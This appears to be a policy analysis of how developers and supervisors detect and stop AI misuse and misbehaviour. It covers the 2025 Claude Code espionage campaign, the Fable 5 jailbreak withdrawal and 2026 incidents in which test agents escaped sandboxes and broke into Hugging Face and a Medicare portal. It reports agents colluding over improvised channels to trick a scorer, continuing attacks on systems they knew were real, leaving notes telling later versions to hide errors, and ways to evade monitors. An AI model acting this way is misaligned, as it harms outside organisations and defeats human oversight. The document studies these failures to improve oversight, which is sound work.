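If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt and cutting the person off, someone who keeps trying has about a 9 per cent chance of ever succeeding. A developer that notices failed attempts can therefore often stop the person in time.

But the same user with ten accounts would have a 62 per cent chance. Bans are much more effective if the developer knows who its customers are and can keep a banned person from returning. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one particular behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Someone with a universal jailbreak would not need 69 attempts for each answer.

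Monitoring requires records of how customers have used a model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that eligible customers could use the model with no data retention until it had a new system ready, which will keep the records in storage that the customer controls. Without retained records, filters can still check each request as it arrives. But if Anthropic learns in October what a weapons project looks like, it cannot search September's conversations for the same pattern. A supervisor would want to know which customers have this exemption and who may search the records under the new system.

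### The exposure window

The time during which a dangerous use can continue has three parts:

exposure window = detection delay + decision time + switch-off time

Decision time is how long it takes to establish the facts and choose what to do. Switch-off time is how long the ban, filter or withdrawal takes to work. Oversight after release can prevent a harm only if the window is shorter than the time the harm takes to become irreversible.

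A model can answer a question about weapons in seconds. If the answer contains the one thing a skilled person was missing, switching the model off an hour later protects the public from that person no better than switching it off a month later. Acting sooner limits how many other people get the same answer, but only blocking it in real time keeps it from the first person. A developer that finds out later can still alert the police.

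A novice, by contrast, gets help in many pieces. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the core sequence. A developer that noticed such a project and closed the account in the second week would have cut off most of the help. The novice could then turn to another company's model or to a published one, so closing the account protects less when those alternatives are better. Still, bans and withdrawal are considerably more useful against the CB-1 danger of many people with little skill than against the CB-2 danger, where one answer to an expert could be enough.

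### The espionage campaign of 2025

An attack on a computer network also has many steps, and most of them happen through the model, where the developer can see them. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

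The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and spread the work across many accounts. A filter that judged each request separately had little to flag, but the attackers' sustained activity gave them away.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, told Congress that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automatic alert prompted staff to investigate immediately. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The last accounts could therefore have been in use for up to 24 days, most of that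 time before Anthropic detected the campaign.

That was too long to stop the first intrusions. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network behind it. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Not counting the time spent collecting passwords in between, an intrusion that went smoothly could take under half a day from the first scan to the stolen data. A developer would have to detect and stop such an attack within hours.

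The bans stopped the group from using those accounts to attack anyone else. Most of the attempts were already failing, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery, so nobody can say how many intrusions the bans prevented. The bans also didn't undo the successful intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so the warnings were as important as the bans.

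Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, accepts that a two-week response was fast by ordinary standards. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, he objects that it was slow compared with the attack, since defenders who share information by human means cannot keep up with software. He overstates the attack's speed by repeating a figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. His objection still holds, because the intrusions took hours and the response took weeks.

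The two-week figure probably also makes detection look faster than it is. It counts from the first activity Anthropic could confirm, though there may have been earlier activity, and it leaves out campaigns that nobody has caught, since their delay can't be measured. Anthropic has kept finding more campaigns. Malpedia's entry on this one links to a September 2026 misuse report and lists 37 of the codes Anthropic gives to such groups. Regular detection is encouraging, but a supervisor can't tell whether 37 is most of the groups without knowing how many went unnoticed. Specialists could help find out by running mock campaigns from ordinary accounts and timing how long the developer takes to notice.

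### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

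Anthropic switched off Fable 5 quickly after receiving the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had set a script to send the model a greeting about once a minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports that it stopped answering him at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message told users to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the kind of fallback O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers prepare.

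The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputes that this was serious. It says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the technique got past the filter only within its safety margin, where it blocks work that is probably harmless.

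Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report any malicious activity.

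The case shows that a developer can withdraw a frontier model from all public use in an evening, and that a government can make it do so. Before June 2026, sceptics could reasonably doubt both. The case also shows that withdrawal can be temporary, with the developer repairing the model and then restoring access, as O'Brien and colleagues had proposed.

This case proves much less about weapons. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses depended on it, and customers had other models to use. O'Brien and colleagues warned that dependence would make restrictions harder to impose, and a withdrawal after a year might meet far more resistance. Detection was also unusually easy, because the people who found the weakness reported it. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would not have reported it, and a delay of weeks or months in detection would then have mattered far more than the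 time taken to switch the model off, which was under five hours.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer or government found out | Automatic alert after sustained activity | Report by outside researchers |
| Detection delay | Up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack | At most three days after launch, including the decision |
| Response | Bans on particular accounts, over ten days | Withdrawal for all users, in under five hours |
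| People who lost access | Suspected attackers | Everyone |

Withdrawal was faster than the bans because nobody had to work out which users were dangerous, but it also cut off harmless users for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic is right that the weakness was minor, the government took a useful product away from the public over something that competing models could already do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish a detailed case against its account, and the original order contained no specifics. Some people in the industry also disliked the arrangements that followed. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

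Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what users can do with existing tools (uplift), how many different attacks it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale could speed up decisions, since officials and companies would no longer have to argue about the standard while the model was running.

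The draft suits cyberattacks better than biology. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and the company promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. With a pathogen, waiting for visible damage would mean waiting for an outbreak. For biological and chemical weapons, a large gain in capability would have to trigger the response, even with no sign that anyone had used it.

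## Dangers that arise in training and internal use

Amazon's researchers could find the weakness in Claude Fable 5 because the model was commercially available. Outsiders cannot test a model they don't know exists. By the time a launch review begins, the developer's staff may already have been using the model with fewer safeguards than the public version will have.

### Why a launch review can come too late

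In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, argued against relying on launch reviews. Testing a car, a toy or a medicine before sale is early enough because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. But an AI model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still on its developer's servers. Thieves may copy the weights. Employees may secretly misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent may also pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside hardware, and this could happen even during training.

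METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company. It also wanted them to secure one model's weights before building a more powerful model, and to monitor their own agents. It compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anyone has a product.

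METR called reviews before release probably necessary, because they can stop criminals from exploiting a public model and stop knowledge of weapons from spreading widely. But its argument implies that a company shouldn't treat a model as safe merely because nobody outside the company has it yet.

METR called training "much less reversible" than public release or internal use. A developer can prevent new harm from either use by ending it, but the weights still exist after a training run ends, and they may be stolen. The developer could delete them, but it has usually paid a great deal for them. On this reasoning, the decision to start training may be the one that most needs a second opinion, and a release gate does not cover it.

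The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model's weights have been stolen. Tom's Hardware describes how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a chain of breaches at outside firms, but they could only use the model and did not get a copy. The argument about employees rests mostly on their opportunity, since they often have versions of a model that comply with any request. The evidence is much stronger for agents, which broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026.

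### What the law covers before release

Most AI law applies mainly when a company offers a model to others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026 and finds that each leaves some internal use uncovered.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use most directly. Large developers must publish how they assess the risk that internal use will cause a catastrophe, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send officials a confidential summary of their assessments every three months. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". Developers also set their own criteria for which changes to a model they must disclose. A model could pass an assessment in January, then learn the company's code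 and gain new tools in February, without any single change seeming important enough to report.

Because summaries come every three months, officials will wait about 45 days on average to read about a problem that a developer notices at a random point in the quarter. Both laws require quicker reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The limit is 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. But the developer has to notice the incident first. Officials also receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them a way to check what the developer tells them.

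The EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. But developers must give the EU a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place the model on the market. For a model that a developer uses only internally, officials mainly get a general description of the developer's safety procedures, plus a report if something serious goes wrong.

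A federal bill in the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials ask developers for code, training data and weights. But a developer that refused would be barred only from releasing the model outside the company, so one that planned to keep the model in-house would lose little by refusing. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could ask about it, and a model with no customers generates no complaints or press coverage. New York reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, but they don't have to list their internal models.

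In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest information that officials could ask developers to report, such as how long models work without a person steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Publishing all the details might reveal research plans to competitors or help a misaligned model evade its monitors, so the paper suggests publishing short summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators.

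### Three incidents and how long they went unnoticed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: a research prototype that it never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the version it sells. According to OpenAI, agents running on these models got out of the test environment and onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

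Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking the attack to its own models, and it said so publicly the next day.

The announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious case, a model got into a company database holding several hundred rows of real data.

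OpenAI was also searching its own records, and in mid-August it found an earlier case. On 18 June, one of its agents entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way round the portal's refusals. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI also identified activity on three other Australian government websites, which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described as normal use of public information.

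| | Claude models, three organisations | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | OpenAI agents, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break-in | April | 18 June | 11 July |
| Developer found out | 23–24 July | Mid-August | 20 July |
| Detection delay for the developer | About 12 to 16 weeks | About 8 weeks | 9 days |
| Developer told the victim | 27 July | 10 September | 20 July |
| Had the victim noticed? | No, at the two organisations Anthropic could reach | No | Yes, by 16 July |

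The delay was shortest in the only case where the victim had noticed. The developers found the other two break-ins because they went looking after the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been less alert, all three might have stayed hidden for longer. The table also leaves out any break-in that nobody has found.

After OpenAI found the break-in, it delayed telling Australia because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email reached a public inbox 84 days after the break-in. Staff read it the next day but took four more days to notify Australia's signals intelligence agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*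 (2026) adds that Australia's own investigation will cover why government systems failed to detect the agent.

Stopping a model inside a company can also take longer than withdrawing it from the public. OpenAI stopped the hacking test soon after investigating the 19 July alert, but it did not end all training and use of the research prototype until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 for every customer in under five hours. A public model runs as a service that the company can close, whereas researchers may be running copies of an internal model in many experiments at once.

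None of the three incidents was an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody died, the agents appear to have taken only a limited amount of data, and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials. But the agents' aims probably limited the damage more than anyone's defences did. According to both companies, the models were trying to complete tasks that their developers had set, and a power cut or a pathogen would not have helped them do so.

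The incidents therefore show that a model can break into outside organisations before release, and that a developer with full records may not find out for weeks. Nobody can tell from them how likely an agent is to attempt something worse. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one. That view depends on more capable models failing in similar ways with worse results.

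OpenAI says that the systems it uses to protect customers would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. But developers choose to run models without those safeguards in ordinary research as well as in hacking tests, so the problem isn't limited to unusual tests. If agents in a later test tried to copy their own weights to an outside server, even the shortest of these delays would be far too long.

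### What a release gate would have changed

A release gate would probably not have prevented any of the three break-ins. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to reach a reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol might have reached one, but the reviewer would have been judging the version with safeguards. The Claude models' break-ins happened during the kind of tests reviewers rely on, so the results would have arrived after the harm. The Medicare case was discovered during a review of past training and testing, and none of the published accounts links it to a launch.

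Three break-ins that began inside companies can show that the gate leaves something out, but they are poor evidence of how well it would prevent public misuse, which is its main purpose. Misuse that the gate prevented would not appear in a table of incidents.

A reviewer might also influence what a developer does before launch. A developer that needs permission to release its next model has a reason to behave well in the meantime, and the reviewer could demand proof that earlier tests ran in a secure environment. This could work even for a prototype that stays in-house, if the developer has other models to sell. But a reviewer can only judge past conduct it knows about. In June, Anthropic did not know what its models had done in April, so it could not have told a reviewer.

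### Tests that cause harm

The attack on Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's cases happened while the companies were measuring how well models could hack. Companies need these measurements to decide whether a model's abilities are too dangerous for release. To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that would block it in public use. The model is then least restrained when nobody yet knows how capable it is.

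Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in every 23,500. They were not independent, because four hit the same organisation in the same exercise, so one badly configured exercise can cause most of the harm. Still, if a gate led developers to run twice as many tests in equally insecure environments, they should expect roughly twice as many break-ins. The worst-case tests that a reviewer should require before a developer publishes a model's weights carry extra risk, because the testers deliberately train the model to be more dangerous.

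Better isolation is the obvious remedy, and both companies have promised it, but it is hard to combine with the realism testers need to keep models from recognising a test. Anthropic's cases show the opposite danger, that a model can wrongly believe it is in a test. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the exercises. When Claude came across real companies, it mostly treated them as part of the simulation.

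The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself again that it was not. A newer research model worked out that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend.

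If developers train models on thousands of artificial emergencies, the models may come to assume that any strange situation is artificial. That would make tests less informative and the models more dangerous when a situation is real. Clearer instructions might help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits.

A reviewer could refuse to accept results unless an independent engineer had checked beforehand that the test environment was sealed. The same rule should cover outside firms and government testers, since Anthropic's cases all involved an outside firm's exercises. The check might happen months before the developer applied to release anything, so a safe gate needs some oversight that starts long before the application.

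### What supervisors might have changed

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and use a message board that agents had improvised.
- On 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
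- On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents reached the internet again the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

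The restart on 7 July was probably a supervisor's best opportunity to intervene. OpenAI already had proof that agents in a test could take over part of its systems, so a supervisor could reasonably have asked it to explain how the agents had done this and what else they might try. Delaying the tests for a week would have been a minor setback. But the supervisor would have had only two days to learn of the problem and act.

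A supervisor who spoke only to senior staff might have known no more than they did. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July how much the agents were communicating, although another team had noticed such messages in May. Someone who regularly talked to both teams might have put the two facts together. This is an advantage of having an outsider inside the company, but a supervisor might not have asked the right people. The on-call staff had the evidence on 27 June and still saw no reason to stop.

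The evidence that supervision would have helped is better for Anthropic in one respect. Staff started searching on 23 July, found suspicious runs that day, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The records had existed since April, so a supervisor who asked in May whether any test had reached the internet would probably have had an answer within days. That would have been too late for the organisations Claude had already entered, but it could have protected later ones.

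A supervisor might also have prevented the earliest cases by requiring Anthropic to check its test environments first. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before testing and watching the logs during the tests. Neither of these needs advanced science, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had done enough of either, and a supervisor might have overlooked the same risk.

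A supervisor of several developers can also check whether a problem found at one company exists at the others. Anthropic voluntarily began such a search two days after OpenAI's announcement and urged other laboratories to do the same. A supervisor could have required all of them to search without waiting for a public announcement. OpenAI's discoveries of 27 June and 5 July might then have led to a search at Anthropic several weeks sooner.

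Supervision was less likely to have prevented the Medicare break-in than the others, because the agent was doing ordinary research on the web and a supervisor with limited time would have paid more attention to the hacking tests. But supervision could have led to an earlier warning. OpenAI emailed Australia nearly four weeks after discovering the break-in. A supervisor who knew of the discovery in August could have required an immediate notice, with details to follow.

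Supervisors could therefore plausibly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and limited the harm in Anthropic's cases. In Australia, they would mostly have sped up the warning. These judgements about what might have happened depend on companies' accounts of their own failures. The best direct evidence of what outsiders can find inside a developer comes from two short assessments.

### The first two embedded assessments

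In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR said that one of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This supports giving outside testers access to a company's internal systems, because testers who only send requests to a model would not have that knowledge.

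The assessment was small, with one person examining a subset of one company's monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic's earliest known break-ins happened the following month, in an outside firm's test environment, and Anthropic did not find them until July. It would be unfair to blame METR, whose pilot covered a different set of systems. But a good assessment of one part of a company should not be taken as assurance about the rest. This is why it is valuable for supervisors to be free to choose what they examine, though they can also choose badly.

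*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an assessment at OpenAI that began after the harm had occurred. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what its agents had done. They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

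They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway. A developer that thought its agents were only looking for answers might hide the answers more carefully but leave the incentive to trick the scorer in place.

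The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The account of missed warnings above therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. The investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

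OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about this report, but the arrangement would be a poor general rule because it lets the company under investigation decide which findings the public may read.

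According to The Decoder, METR would want a full investigation to establish whether agents had tried to deceive people, whether particular training had encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that shorter inquiries could meanwhile give the public the basic facts. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give some assessors months to work, which should allow them to examine more than an investigator can in six days.

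Understanding the causes may also require access to training. Apollo Research argues that developers know their own training runs best but have less reason to specialise in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not share. An outside group could develop that expertise and use it at several companies. It could also examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo offers such services, so it stands to benefit from the idea. Its reasoning depends on several developers taking part, because a group that sees only one company has nothing to compare it with.

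Developers have reasons to avoid voluntary assessments. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may uncover something embarrassing, and that a court may order a company to hand over what the assessors wrote. A federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites assessors in takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. A legal duty on every large developer to undergo assessment would remove that disadvantage and cover companies that have never volunteered.

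## Whether supervisors would notice in time and could order a stop

Even if the law required every large developer to admit outside assessors, the assessors would still have to spot a danger, and someone would have to intervene before the damage became permanent.

### Four conditions that must all hold

Supervision prevents an irreversible harm only if four things happen. It has to cover the activity that would cause the harm. Someone has to recognise the danger. The warning has to reach a person with the authority to intervene, and that person has to act in time. Let *c*, *r*, *a* and *t* be the chances of these four things, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that supervision works is then

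*c* × *r* × *a* × *t*

If supervisors have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, they would stop a given danger about 66 per cent of the time, and their chance of stopping three in a row would be about 28 per cent. Nobody has measured the real figures, and 90 per cent may be too high.

To succeed 95 per cent of the time overall, supervisors would need each step to work about 98.7 per cent of the time. Improving a step that already works well does little to raise the overall success rate. A second, independent team that is also 90 per cent likely to recognise a danger would raise *r* to 99 per cent, but the overall rate only to 72 per cent. If warnings reach someone with authority only three times in ten, the overall rate cannot exceed 30 per cent, however good the assessors are.

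The steps also tend to fail together, because a secretive company makes all of them harder. Suppose that half of the companies are open and half are secretive, and that each step works 99 per cent of the time at the open ones and 81 per cent at the secretive ones. The average for each step is still 90 per cent, and the overall success rate rises slightly, to about 70 per cent. But supervision fails 4 per cent of the time at the open companies and 57 per cent at the secretive ones. Companies that volunteer for assessment are probably the open ones, so their results will make supervision look better than it would be across the industry.

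A release gate also depends on a chain of steps. In the earlier example, the tests caught half of the dangerous models and the reviewer blocked four out of five of those, so the gate stopped 40 per cent. Both sets of numbers are invented, so they can't show which approach is better, only where to look for weaknesses.

### What the November agreements cover

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 are a useful test of how much outsiders can currently see. thezvi quotes the following terms from the company's announcement.

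| Assessor | What it examines | Limits | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | That run only, with a broader check of monitoring still under negotiation | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
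| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Some of this access is deep. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see code, datasets and training results, including models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and can question partly trained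 versions of a model. This access matters because OpenAI has already found a model misbehaving in training. GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, and tests of the finished product alone would not have shown this happening.

thezvi points out that, under the agreements, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their work focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so it mostly leaves out protecting the model weights from theft.

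The scope may also be shrinking. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published by EconoTimes on 4 December, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a small news site, and OpenAI may see the matter differently. If Meinke is right, coverage is now the weakest step. For example, if assessors look at a quarter of the risky activity and every later step works 90 per cent of the time, supervision succeeds about 18 per cent of the time.

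METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. Several participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. But companies could decline to take part, and participants approved which private information could be made public.

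No common standard governs the access that developers give outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer can describe either six weeks or four months of access as appropriate.

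### What assessors have recognised

Outsiders can recognise a danger quickly when they have good access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitored its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex agents to get round security limits and use all the permissions of the person running them. OpenAI already had strong reason to search for these weaknesses itself.

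What happened next is less clear. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

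Apollo's agreement improves on this in one respect. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls it essential that OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo may also say how a removal affects its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing and how much it matters.

Finding a weakness is also easier than noticing that an agent is exploiting it. The METR and Redwood researchers had three weeks to think about what an agent might do. To catch a real attempt, someone would have to pick the agent's actions out of a great deal of ordinary activity, possibly within hours. Neither the review nor the November agreements test whether outsiders could do that.

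### Getting a warning to someone who can act

Employees are often the first to know that something is wrong, so an outsider who can talk to them freely may hear about it early. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but it can speak only to those OpenAI has authorised. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

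These rules look more restrictive after a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the outside investigators' technical contact. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

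OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle which account is right. But even if OpenAI's is accurate, an employee who isn't sure whether the rules treat helping an assessor as leaking a secret now has a strong reason to say nothing.

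The companies have a serious reason for caution. The Straits Times reports that they fear evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, and the same few organisations work for several developers. A public supervisor could address this concern better than a private assessor can, because the law could punish an official who leaked. The law could also give employees a protected right to speak to that official without the company's permission.

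A warning that leaves the company still has to reach someone who can act on it. The terms that thezvi quotes cover access, publication and the removal of secrets. They don't give assessors the power to stop a training run, and they include no procedure for taking an urgent finding to a public authority. OpenAI says that Transluce's second assessment will include information on how test results inform release decisions, which would at least show outsiders whether anyone acts on the findings.

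When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its nonprofit parent to keep control of safety decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has campaigned over the restructuring, argues that these commitments also cover decisions about how to test an unreleased model, how to supervise it, and how soon to resume after an escape. If that is right, the nonprofit could have stopped the hacking tests from restarting on 7 July. But the committee belongs to the organisation it oversees, and an assessor's warning reaches the committee only if somebody in the company passes it on.

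### Who can legally order a stop

Public authorities already have some power over frontier models, but most of it applies once a developer offers a model to others or has broken the law.

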